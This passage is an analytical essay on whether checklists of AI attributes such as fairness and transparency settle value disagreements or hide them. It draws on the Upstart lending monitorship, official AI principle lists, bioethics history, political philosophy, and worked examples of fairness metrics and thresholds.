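# Do checklists of attributes such as fairness, transparency and reliability resolve disagreements about values, or conceal them?

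## What attribute lists are, and four things they can do to a disagreement

An attribute list is a checklist of properties that a system or institution should have, such as fairness, transparency and reliability. Governments, companies and standards bodies publish these lists, often when people are arguing about what a technology should be allowed to do. Researchers have studied the lists for artificial intelligence (AI) most closely. Opponents in such an argument can often sign the same list, but scholars in several fields have reached opposite conclusions about whether those opponents then agree on any particular system.

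Suppose a lender wants to screen loan applications with a machine-learning model. Its critics fear that the model will reject people from poor or minority groups who would have repaid. The lender believes that the model will find good borrowers whom older credit scores miss. Both sides can accept that the lender should be allowed to use the model as long as it is fair, transparent and reliable, and this seems to settle the argument.

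Upstart, a US company whose lending platform relies on such a model, went through much the same sequence. In December 2020 it agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, that the law firm Relman Colfax would serve as an independent monitor and test whether the model had an adverse impact on any legally protected group (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). Both sides soon used the same vocabulary. In a release from the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021), an Upstart vice president, Nat Hoopes, urged lenders to optimise their models "for fairness and inclusion, as well as accuracy", while the advocates called for transparent testing and for algorithms that "generate fair outcomes for borrowers". Yet by March 2024, Relman Colfax reported, the parties were at an impasse.

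### Three lists in official use

The European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI set out seven requirements in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), after a draft drew more than 500 comments. In July 2020 the group added an assessment list, which the Commission describes as a self-assessment "checklist" for developers and deployers of AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a section of its AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST is now revising. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted five principles in May 2019 and updated them in May 2024; 47 governments and other jurisdictions adhere to them. The items below keep the documents' wording, with similar ones side by side.

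| Subject | European Commission | NIST | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair – with harmful bias managed | Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy |
| Transparency | Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency and explainability |
| Reliability and safety | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Robustness, security and safety |
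| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | (under human rights) |
| Accountability | Accountability | (with transparency) | Accountability |
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | no separate item | no separate item |
| Wider society | Societal and environmental well-being | no separate item | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |

These documents are similar enough that *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) treats them, together with one from UNESCO, as consolidating a single notion of trustworthy AI. Several research teams have compared much larger collections of lists to find out how far the shared words have the same meanings.

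Each document also explains its items, but the explanations don't settle how to judge whether a system meets them. The Commission explains fairness by saying that "unfair bias must be avoided", which presupposes a way to tell unfair bias from other bias. NIST takes its definition of reliability from an international standard. Under that definition, a reliable item can "perform as required" without breaking down over a stated period and in stated circumstances, but someone still has to decide what is required. NIST acknowledges that fairness is hard to define because people in different cultures perceive it differently, and that a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities.

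### From a word to a verdict

To get from "the system must be fair" to "this system may be used", people have to make three more decisions. They choose a definition of the attribute, then a measure (a quantity they can compute to stand for the attribute), and then a threshold (the value the measure must reach for the attribute to count as satisfied).

Social scientists have long had to measure contested things such as democracy or ideology, and they have an established scheme for most of that path. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt it to AI. They start with a "background concept", the full range of meanings people attach to a word, and narrow it to an explicit definition. They use the definition to build a measuring instrument, then apply the instrument to obtain measurements.

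Their running example is text that demeans social groups. At the definition step, an evaluator picks the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and specifies which linguistic patterns count, for example equating a group with an animal or a disease. At the measure step, the evaluator chooses who will look for the patterns. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups know how it feels to receive the insults, and crowdworkers are cheap but may need more training. These annotators count occurrences, and the evaluator adds up the counts. The scheme has no threshold for deciding whether a system with that total is acceptable. NIST advises organisations to use human judgment in choosing both the metrics and the "precise threshold values", but sets no thresholds itself.

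A value judgment can enter at each of these steps. At the first, the drafters of a list decide what belongs on it, as the gaps in the table suggest. The stakes are often higher at the definition step, as in lending law. US fair-lending practice has traditionally looked for equal outcomes, and so compares loan approval rates or interest rates between groups. *Modernizing Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2024) instead calls for attention to differences in how accurately a model identifies creditworthy people in each group. A lender that approved 60% of applicants in both groups, but chose well in one and almost at random in the other, would be fair by the first definition and unfair by the second.

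Specialists have not agreed at this step either. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers on the trustworthiness of AI from two leading AI ethics conferences and sorted their definitions into seven themes, some of them in tension. One school bases trust on being able to see how a system works, another on its proven reliability, however opaque it may be. The review found no consensus on what counts as a valid measurement, and 34 of the 43 papers offered no explicit method for verifying or validating one. Because it covers research papers that use the word "trustworthiness", the review is direct evidence about scholars but only indirect evidence about the officials and companies who apply the lists.

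The measure step is sometimes more technical, but it can still involve values. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish two kinds of disagreement. People who share one understanding of fairness may disagree about how best to compute it, which is largely a dispute about assumptions and data. People who appear to disagree about formulas may in fact hold different understandings of fairness, which is a dispute about values. Jacobs and Wallach add that values also play a part in the first kind, as in one of their examples. Some US health systems used models to find the patients with the greatest need of extra care, and measured need by the cost of care. Patients with poor access to doctors run up lower costs at the same level of illness. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected for the programme were Black. Even if everyone involved had agreed on the definition,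 "greatest need", the choice of measure would still have determined who got help.

### One thousand applicants

The measures that matter most in disputes about fairness are simple fractions. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 500 of them would default (fail to repay). The lender's system flags 500 applicants as likely defaulters, 400 of them correctly, and the lender refuses all 500.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
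|---|---|---|---|
| Will default | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Will repay | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the property the system is meant to predict. Here the property is defaulting, and the base rate is 500 in 1,000, or 50%. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the property whom the system flags, here 100 of the 500 who would repay, or 20%. ("Positive" means only that the system has raised a flag, which is bad news for the applicant.) The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the property whom the system misses, here 100 of the 500 defaulters, also 20%. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who have the property, here 400 of 500, or 80%.

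Two of these fractions involve the same 100 people, the good borrowers whom the lender refuses. The false positive rate is their share of everyone who would repay, which is a creditworthy applicant's chance of being refused. Precision depends on their share of everyone the system flagged, and a loan officer can use it to judge how far to trust a flag. Both shares are 20% here, but only because the number of people flagged happens to equal the number who would repay.

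If a regulator permits a false positive rate of up to 20%, the system passes, but if the limit is 15% it fails, because the lender may then refuse at most 75 of the 500 people who would repay. The lender can meet the stricter limit with the same model by flagging only the applicants with the highest predicted risk, but it will then normally lend to more than 100 people who default. The limit therefore determines how the harm from mistakes is divided between the lender and the applicants it wrongly refuses. NIST says that analysis can show that such trade-offs exist and how large they are, but that how to resolve them depends on the values at play.

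### Agreement, settlement, relocation, concealment

The most ambitious hope for a list that two sides have signed is *agreement*, which means that they now reach the same verdicts on hard cases. An observer can test for it by giving the lender and its critics the same set of screening systems, with all their error figures, asking each side separately which ones may be used, and comparing the answers. The cases have to be hard, since nobody on either side would defend a model that refused people at random. Signing the list does not show agreement, because a signatory has not yet had to give a verdict on any case.

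A weaker outcome is *settlement*, in which the parties still differ but accept one decision as binding, as litigants usually do after a final judgment. Their separate verdicts would still diverge in the exercise just described, so the evidence of settlement has to come from their conduct. The losing side carries out the decision even though it still thinks the decision is wrong.

*Relocation* means that the disagreement persists and people decide it at a later step, such as the choice of measure or threshold. An observer can detect it by following the record from attribute to threshold, finding where the original opponents disagree again, and checking whether the choice made there changes the verdict. Suppose the critics want the 15% limit, the lender wants 20%, and the system passes under one but not the other. Their dispute about whether to allow the system has then become a dispute about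 which limit to set.

*Concealment* is relocation, intended or not, in which the people affected cannot see that anyone made a value judgment, or cannot see who made it. The test is whether a refused applicant could learn from the documents open to her that there was a choice between measures or limits, what the alternatives were, and who chose. Publishing a formula may not be enough. Jacobs and Wallach argue that conducting a debate about values in mathematical terms puts it out of reach of the people the system is most likely to affect.

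Relocation changes where a dispute is decided, while concealment limits who can see it. Evidence that a dispute has moved to the choice of threshold is not evidence that anyone has hidden it, because a regulator can debate the limit in public, publish its reasons and record how each member voted. Secrecy also proves little on its own, because an unpublished threshold may be one that all sides would have chosen. A relocated dispute can also be settled, if the parties fight over the limit and then abide by the regulator's figure.

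The Upstart case shows how the tests apply to a real record. Under the 2020 agreement, the monitor was to look for less discriminatory practices that would maintain the model's predictiveness, and the parties later disagreed over that condition when the monitor proposed an alternative model. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*, the parties report that Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations but rejected this one, saying it would reduce accuracy too much. Upstart offered its own alternative, whose benefits the monitor did not validate.

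In its final report, the monitor, Relman Colfax, described the open question as whether the alternative's performance would be "comparable" to the existing model's, given the company's legitimate business needs. The monitor wanted the comparison to allow for uncertainty about any model's future performance. American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* quotes the monitor calling the issue "critical" and pointing to the assumption that an alternative is viable only if its performance is "exactly equal to a baseline model" on a chosen metric.

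The parties worked from common attributes but reached an impasse, so they had neither agreed on a verdict nor settled their dispute. The dispute had moved to the question of how large a loss of accuracy still counts as no loss. It was not concealed, because the monitor published its reports and the parties themselves announced the point on which they had failed to agree.

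## The case that lists resolve disagreement

Upstart and its critics reached an impasse, but one failed negotiation doesn't discredit the practice of writing lists. Scholars offer two arguments that could support it. One is that people with opposed moral outlooks can still agree on what to do, so a shared list may record a real, if partial, agreement. The other is that even when people continue to disagree, the losers have reason to accept a list produced by a fair procedure, which would settle the dispute without bringing the two sides into agreement.

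### Agreeing on the answer but not on the reasons

Judges on the same court often belong to rival schools of thought, and they would finish few cases if they had to settle their philosophical differences first. The US legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that they usually agree on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, and leave the deeper theory alone. He called this an *incompletely theorized agreement*. Such agreements are common outside courts too. One legislator may vote to protect endangered species because she thinks humans have duties to nature, and another because a rare plant might yield a drug. They can pass the law without deciding who is right.

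Sunstein writes that when people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. He thinks the habit keeps societies stable and lets people show respect for one another, since nobody has to give up a deep conviction to get a case decided. He does not treat the habit as a poor substitute for real agreement.

The political philosopher John Rawls argued something similar about whole societies. People in a free society will always hold different but reasonable religions and philosophies, he thought, but they can support the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. He called this an *overlapping consensus* and distinguished it from a truce, which each side keeps only until it is strong enough to break it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, gives human rights as a possible example. Some people support them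 because they hold life sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have a good record of reducing harm.

In an overlapping consensus, people accept the same principles for different reasons. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, thinks it is good if people sign lists of AI principles for different reasons, but a problem if they disagree about what the principles mean or whom they cover. He adds that a real consensus would have to include people from many cultures, give concrete guidance, and last after people have seen the principles in use. In 2020 he thought it might be premature to talk of such a consensus on AI.

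The version closest to a working checklist comes from medicine. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice. In later editions they argued that these express a "common morality", a set of norms, such as telling the truth and not killing, that everyone committed to living morally already shares, whatever their culture. If Beauchamp and Childress are right, the drafters of a list are writing down an agreement that already exists and do not have to create one.

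Writers on AI borrowed the scheme directly. According to *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019), Josh Cowls and Luciano Floridi condensed many AI lists into the same four principles plus a fifth, "explicability", but the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt doubts that what worked for medicine will work for AI.

The claim about common morality covers only very general norms. To reach a decision about a patient, Beauchamp and Childress say, people also have to *specify* the principles, by spelling out what they require in a type of situation, and *balance* them when they conflict. A hospital might specify respect for autonomy as "do not operate on a competent adult who refuses". Its doctors then need a test of competence, and they need to decide what to do about a patient who refused yesterday and is delirious today. Beauchamp and Childress accept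 that reasonable people may specify the same principle differently. They never expected principles alone to settle cases. *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, their Bioethics Today article for the book's fortieth anniversary, quotes their original book proposal, which promised to use principles to help resolve cases and to use cases to test the principles.

### A commission that agreed on cases

The best-known historical evidence for partial agreement comes from the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Congress created it in 1974 after a series of scandals. In the most notorious, at Tuskegee, government researchers had studied the course of syphilis in hundreds of African American men without treating them. Five of the eleven commissioners were scientists, and the others included lawyers and theologians. They had to say when researchers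 could enrol children, prisoners and other vulnerable people.

Congress also asked the Commission to identify the ethical principles underlying research on human subjects. Its answer, the Belmont Report, is a list of three attributes: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. According to Bioethics Today's *In Memoriam*, Beauchamp drafted the report as a staff philosopher while he was writing the four-principles book with Childress.

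Another philosopher on the staff, Stephen Toulmin, came away with a low opinion of principles. In a passage quoted by the National Academies, he recalled that the commissioners usually agreed "even about quite detailed recommendations" but not about the principles behind them. Catholic and humanist members each justified the recommendations by their own beliefs. Albert Jonsen, one of the eleven commissioners, drew the same lesson, and he and Toulmin went on to write *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), a defence of reasoning from case to case. A group using this method might start with research nobody objects to, such as weighing healthy children, and then change one feature at a time (a blood sample, a new drug, a child in an orphanage) until some members object. On Jonsen and Toulmin's account, the commissioners were surer of their judgments about such cases than of any general rule.

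The order of events gives them some support. A participant interviewed by the US Department of Health and Human Services recalled that the Commission had to start quickly on the particular studies Congress had ordered, and held its four-day retreat on principles only about halfway through its existence. Work on the cases therefore began before the list existed. *Public Moral Discourse*, published by the National Academies, however, describes the Commission's recommendations as having "rested" on the Belmont principles. Both accounts could be right, since a principle can justify a recommendation that people reached in another way.

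All these witnesses had a stake in the matter. Jonsen and Toulmin used the Commission to argue for casuistry, and Beauchamp spent his career defending principles. In *The Birth of the Belmont Report*, a talk to a later bioethics commission, Jonsen said he had pieced the story together as best he could from his recollections and the record.

Beauchamp's memory of the list is more valuable because it goes against his interest. He told HHS that nobody on the Commission really disputed the wording of the three principles after the retreat. The members discussed what the words meant and how the principles related to one another. The chairman, Kenneth Ryan, insisted on leaving the wording alone, partly because changing it would have opened "a whole new discussion". So the commissioners settled the list's wording without settling its meaning, much as they had made firm recommendations without sharing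 reasons for them.

### Why agreement on cases does not vouch for lists

Sunstein's work shows why the Commission's success is not simply a success for lists. His 1995 account is about people who agree on particulars and leave the abstractions open. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) adds the case of people who agree on an abstraction, such as freedom of speech or equality under the law, but not on what it requires. Sunstein calls this an *incompletely specified agreement*. Almost everyone agrees that murder is wrong, for example, but many of them disagree about abortion. He sees uses for such agreements, especially in writing constitutions, but acknowledges that they can hide how deeply people differ over particular cases.

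Attribute lists are abstract. A lender and its critics who both sign up to "fair" have agreed on a general word without settling whether the lender's model is fair. The commissioners who approved a rule about research on prisoners did the reverse, agreeing on a specific question while leaving the general principles open. Their record shows that people of different outlooks can agree on hard cases, but it doesn't show that signing a list helps them to do so. It may even suggest that people who want agreement should begin with cases and write the list later. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), a recent essay on AI, argues more generally that stated principles leave many decisions open and that somebody has to interpret them in the situation at hand.

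Defenders can answer that abstract agreement is a useful early stage. The framers of a constitution can found a state while disagreeing about what free speech covers, and leave its courts to work out the details over decades. Whittlestone and colleagues similarly argue that AI principles reduce a complicated subject to a few elements that people from different fields can understand, and that they can serve as a basis for later standards and regulation. A list also rules out some replies to criticism, since a company that has signed up to fairness can hardly dismiss a complaint of unfairness as irrelevant.

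However, how much a list rules out depends on its wording. Whittlestone and colleagues point out that nearly everyone can endorse "the benefit of humanity" because the phrase commits them to almost nothing, so adopting it may only postpone the debate. They contrast it with companies' pledges not to develop technology for autonomous weapons. These pledges are specific enough for outsiders to check, and many disagree with them.

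The comparison with constitutions also depends on the courts. "Equality under the law" acquired a definite meaning because judges had the authority to decide cases and the losing parties generally complied. A list without such a body has no comparable way of becoming definite. Anyone who defends lists by citing constitutional history is relying on a procedure to settle disagreements, and needs to say what that procedure is.

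The claim that lists express agreement can still be tested separately. If it is right, people who endorse the same list should define fairness the same way, differ only in the reasons they give, and reach similar verdicts on hard cases. Knowing which principles someone endorses should also help predict their choices, and some experiments have tried to make such predictions. If lists are an early stage in reaching agreement, verdicts should at least move closer together as cases accumulate.

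### Decisions that the losers can accept

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes the "circumstances of politics", in which people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. Rules for lenders are an example. A regulator cannot set the same lender's limit on false positives at both 15% and 20%, so somebody's view has to lose. Waldron argues that a law can deserve respect because of how people made it, even from those who think it mistaken. Majority voting gives each person's view equal weight without requiring the minority to pretend that they have changed their minds.

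A fair procedure guarantees a fair result in some cases but not others, a distinction Rawls drew in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called a criminal trial *imperfect procedural justice* because the defendant is in fact either guilty or innocent, and even a well-run trial can reach the wrong verdict. He called a series of fair bets *pure procedural justice* because nobody can say in advance how much money each gambler ought to end up with, so whatever distribution results is fair. Rawls added that the gamblers must actually have placed the bets. A thief, for example, cannot justify his takings by showing that he might have won the same sum at cards.

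The distinction affects what a regulator can claim about its limit. If no particular limit is correct, a fair hearing makes the chosen limit fair, and the losing side has no complaint about the result. If some limits are unjust, the hearing is more like a trial, and the losers may comply while consistently saying that the regulator got it wrong. Rawls's last point applies in both cases, so a company can't defend its threshold by saying that a public consultation would probably have chosen the same one.

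People who think there is a correct answer also need some reason to trust the procedure to find it. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine one such reason, Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of choosing the better of two options, a majority of three voters is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98% of the time. But if each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters are almost never independent in the way the theorem requires. Weaker versions of the theorem exist, but they could justify trusting a panel of experts as easily as an electorate.

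The most practical account of a fair procedure comes from health care. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin studied how US health insurers decided which treatments to pay for. They concluded that people would not agree on principles for rationing. In 1997 they proposed four conditions, which they called *accountability for reasonableness*, under which patients could still accept a refusal as legitimate. The right-hand column below applies these conditions to the lending example.

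| Condition | What it asks of a health insurer | What it would ask of a body that limits lenders' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Publish decisions and the reasons for them | Publish the limit, the alternatives and the reasons for the choice |
| Relevance | Rely on reasons that fair-minded people accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited money | Rely on reasons that both lenders and applicants could accept as relevant |
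| Revision and appeals | Let people challenge decisions, and revise them when new evidence appears | Let refused applicants and lenders contest the limit |
| Enforcement | Make sure that someone enforces the other three conditions | Give an outside authority the power to check |

A body that met the publicity condition would not be concealing its value judgments. Critics have concentrated on the relevance condition, because somebody has to decide who is fair-minded. If the body rules that lenders' profits are irrelevant, or that a city's history of discrimination is, it settles much of the dispute by deciding what people may argue about. Daniels and Sabin can reply that such a ruling would be public and open to appeal. That makes the ruling easier to contest, but not neutral.

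### Fair process as the source of AI principles

Gabriel brought this tradition to AI. In his 2020 paper, he asks whether people who disagree have a fair way to choose principles for AI. He argues that designers should not look for the true moral theory and build it into machines, because even someone who had found it could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and reason, and would end up imposing it on them.

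One way to settle on principles despite disagreement is to look for an overlapping consensus. Another is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably choose safety, and perhaps some human control and a rule favouring the worst-off. He also considers voting and public discussion, which, unlike the thought experiment, can show both that a principle is justified and that people have actually endorsed it.

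His later work with Geoff Keeling, a colleague at Google, criticises a well-known list of attributes. AI developers often say that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. In the abstract of a talk based on that work, Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, objects that this list gives too little guidance to systems used in many settings by people with competing interests. He also thinks it has the wrong kind of justification, because it neglects the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. He thinks developers should aim instead at whatever principles fair processes produce. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which Gabriel and Keeling wrote with many others, likewise favours principles from fair social deliberation, and allows them to vary with local customs and the activity.

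This defence of lists is conditional. If a company and a representative assembly published identical lists, on Gabriel's view the assembly's would have a claim on people that the company's lacked, though nobody could tell the two apart from the text alone.

Merely collecting many people's opinions does not help either. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that none of three current ways of training AI on human values gives a morally controversial answer political legitimacy. The three are crowdsourced moral judgments, people's ratings of a model's answers, and a written list of principles. Steingrüber and Baum think this argument mistakes the purpose of the methods, which is to put values into a machine once someone has chosen them. A developer can train a model on a written list whether two philosophers or a whole electorate wrote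 it. On either view, the training method does not supply the fair procedure.

### Who decides how to decide?

The most serious objection to settling disagreements by procedure is that it leads to a regress. Every procedure needs rules about who takes part, how much each voice counts and what happens in a tie, and these rules embody values such as equality. Steingrüber and Baum point out that some of the people affected may reasonably reject those values too. If contested values need a fair procedure to justify them, then the values built into the procedure seem to need another procedure, and so on. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem, and present it as a difficulty democrats must address rather than a refutation. Gabriel had already noted the "prospect of regress" in 2020, when he asked whether individuals or states should vote on AI principles.

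The rules can matter as much as the votes. Suppose a panel of three must decide whether fair lending means that a lender's system has equal approval rates, equal false positive rates or equal precision across groups.

| Panel member | Likes best | Likes next | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Equal approval rates | Equal false positive rates | Equal precision |
| B | Equal false positive rates | Equal precision | Equal approval rates |
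| C | Equal precision | Equal approval rates | Equal false positive rates |

The panel prefers, by two votes to one, equal approval rates to equal false positive rates, equal false positive rates to equal precision, and equal precision to equal approval rates. The majority's preferences form a cycle. If the panel first votes between approval rates and false positive rates, and then between the winner and precision, precision wins. If it first votes between false positive rates and precision, and then between the winner and approval rates, approval rates win. Whoever sets the order of votes can therefore choose the result, even though every vote is free and equal.

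Condorcet discovered such circles, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that the problem is general. When there are three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet four mild conditions for every set of rankings that people might hold. The conditions are that the method always gives a consistent ranking, ranks one option above another if everyone does, ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, and lets no single person dictate the result.

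A committee may find it easier to agree on how strict a limit should be than on which kind of fairness to measure. Suppose five members favour limits of 10%, 12%, 15%, 18% and 20%, and each prefers figures closer to their own. Then 15% beats every other figure in a majority vote, whatever the order of the votes. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the middle position always wins in this way if the options lie on a single line and people like them less the further they are from their favourite.

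Waldron argues that no arrangement escapes the regress. Unless appeals go on forever, some person or body has the last word, and a court with the last word judges the acceptability of its own views just as a legislature does. Rule by experts doesn't escape the regress either. Steingrüber and Baum mention a formula that experts might use, which scores each option under several moral theories and weights each score by how likely the theory is to be true. Gabriel objects to such formulas because people who assign different weights would still have no reason to accept the answer.

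People are surer of some values than of others, which may also help resolve disagreement. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that someone could be unsure about most moral questions but still fairly confident that coercion needs a justification. Similarly, people who can't agree on what fair lending means might agree that no applicant group should have fewer votes than another. Whether they do is a factual question, and the answer may vary by country.

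The regress also does not stop procedures from settling disputes. Litigants obey judgments every day without a theory of why courts have authority. But the procedure alone gives a loser who rejects it no reason to accept the result. This is less of a problem where people already recognise a court or legislature than where a new body writes its own rules along with its list.

Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people with very different values may agree only on principles that lack the detail needed to regulate anything, and that whoever added the detail would be imposing it. Gabriel wants a process that includes everyone willing to cooperate and also produces detailed guidance, but these aims are in tension. Majority voting avoids the need for unanimity, but some people then live under rules they reject, and only the fairness of the vote can justify those rules.

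A fair vote can still produce an unjust rule. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that a system trained to please a pool of raters is aligned with that procedure, "not necessarily with justice". If most voters have good credit, they may accept a 20% rate of wrongful refusals that fall on other people. Gabriel accepts the general point and says that a good process must be able to cope with widespread moral error. In Rawls's terms, this treats the choice of principles as more like a trial, which can be fair and still reach the wrong verdict, than a series of fair bets, where any result is fair. The losers may therefore go on arguing that the wrong principles were chosen.

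How much justification a list needs depends partly on whether people can avoid it. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. The refusal may coerce a user who has no practical alternative, but not one who can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop. By the same reasoning, a loan applicant can avoid one lender's odd definition of fairness by going to a competitor, but can't avoid a definition that every lender has to use. Official lists and common standards therefore need a better procedure behind them than a single company's code does.

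If procedures settle disputes over lists, the record should contain an identifiable decision by a body whose authority both sides had already accepted. The losers should comply more readily where the body gave public reasons and heard appeals. The claim would be weaker if losers regularly took the same dispute to another forum, or if nobody could say who had made the decision. Upstart and its critics had no such body, because the company could reject its monitor's advice.

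## The case that lists conceal disagreement, and the reply that measurement exposes it

A company that promises fairness has to interpret its own promise when no outside body has the authority to say what "fair" requires. Critics of attribute lists argue that the disagreement about what is fair then continues out of sight, in the company's choice of definition and measure. Their argument starts from the observation that people can share words such as "fair", "democratic" and "just" for generations while disputing how to use them.

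### Words that people share and dispute

The British philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, compared two disputes about a picture. People who disagree about whether it was painted in oils or tempera mean the same things by those words and can examine the paint. But people who disagree about whether it is a work of art may agree on every visible fact and still differ over what makes something art. Gallie called concepts like art *essentially contested*, and counted democracy and social justice among them. He thought people could defend their own use of these words with respectable arguments and evidence, but that no argument would ever end the dispute.

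To show how this could happen, he invented a sport like skittles. One team cultivates speed, another accuracy and a third swerve. The champions are whichever team plays best, but there is no points system or panel of judges to decide which team that is. Supporters of the fast team call it the true champions, supporters of the accurate team say the same of theirs, and each group tries to win over the others. The groups disagree about which team deserves the title and about what a team must do to deserve it.

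Gallie set several conditions for a contested concept. People use it to praise an achievement whose parts they can rank in different orders, and nobody can predict how its standards will change with circumstances. Each side also knows that others dispute its use of the word. He added two more conditions to rule out cases where the parties merely use one word for two different things. They must all look back to a shared model, as many rival democratic movements look back to the French Revolution, and their competition must plausibly help to sustain or develop what they admire in it.

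He thought social justice has two main versions. In one, people receive what they have earned, and in the other, everyone who cooperates gets enough of what they produce together for a worthwhile life. A banker with the first idea may call a lending model fair if it approves the people most likely to repay, while a campaigner with the second may ask why a poor district has so little credit.

Gallie doubted that a points system could work in his sport, because there is no general way to decide how much accuracy makes up for a lack of speed. A fairness measure with a threshold is a points system of this kind. A company that adopts one decides against people with another idea of fairness, even though nobody has shown that their idea is worse.

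The argument applies to some attributes better than others. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness essentially contested, and fairness meets most of Gallie's conditions. Reliability fits them less well, because people who argue about whether a car's brakes are reliable usually want the brakes to do the same thing and disagree about how many failures to tolerate. Their dispute may still be about values, but it concerns that threshold more than the meaning of the word.

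### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Medical ethics also uses contestable words, and doctors have worked with its four principles for decades. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) attributes the influence of these principles to four things that medicine has and AI development lacks.

Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. Even when they disagree about what would help, they agree on whom they are trying to help. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. Private companies owe their main duty to shareholders, and the people a system judges may want something quite different.

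Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct. The profession came to stress patients' autonomy much later, and its worst failures often prompted such changes. The codes of the two largest computing associations are short and theoretical by comparison.

Over that history, doctors have found ways to put principles into practice. Hospitals have ethics committees and written policies, so a doctor choosing a treatment rarely reasons directly from "beneficence". She follows a policy or an earlier case in which colleagues have already worked out what the principle means.

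The fourth thing is accountability. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose her licence or be sued for malpractice, whereas a software engineer expelled from a professional association can go on working. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which the mere existence of a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. He wrote before the European Union adopted its AI Act, and the gap in legal accountability has narrowed since.

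Without these supports, Mittelstadt argues, developers interpret contested words as they see fit. Statements that rely on such words "hide points of political and ethical conflict", which emerge only when somebody applies the statements. He also argues that each step from the word to the requirement needs its own justification. If everyone endorses fairness and a developer interprets it as equal approval rates, the endorsement does nothing to justify that interpretation, because many of the people who gave it may have wanted something else.

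The comparison with medicine shows that AI developers lack good ways of resolving disputes over meaning, but not that those disputes are hidden. Members of a trade without a licensing board could still argue in public about every choice they make.

Readers of a list can also miss conflicts between its items, because each item seems reasonable on its own. Whittlestone and colleagues cite a House of Lords committee, which held that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it can fully explain its decisions. Some systems diagnose illnesses more accurately than doctors but may be unable to do this, so a hospital that followed the committee's rule could lose patients whom such a system would have saved. Google DeepMind and the Royal Free Hospital in London faced a similar conflict between protecting patients' records and using them to detect acute kidney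 injury earlier.

Whittlestone and colleagues want people to write these tensions down and work out how to resolve them in particular cases. They add that some tensions come only from the limits of current technology, and that researchers may later find a way to get more of both values.

### From a promise to a pass

To illustrate the critics' claim, suppose a lender promises that its model will be fair. Some of the lender's critics welcome the promise because they expect equal approval rates across groups. Others expect creditworthy people in every group to have the same chance of a loan. Everyone agrees to the promise without anyone asking which of these the lender means.

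The lender's analysts then need a number. They borrow the four-fifths rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission applies to hiring. Under this rule, if an employer selects people from one group at less than 80% of the rate for another, the gap is strong evidence of unlawful discrimination. The rule is well known and easy to compute, so it becomes the default. The results might look like this:

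| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Applicants who would repay | 300 | 300 |
| All approvals | 300 | 250 |
| Approvals among those who would repay | 270 | 180 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 50% |
| Refusal rate among those who would repay | 10% | 40% |

Group B's approval rate is 83% of group A's, so the model passes. But a creditworthy applicant in group B is four times as likely to be refused as one in group A.

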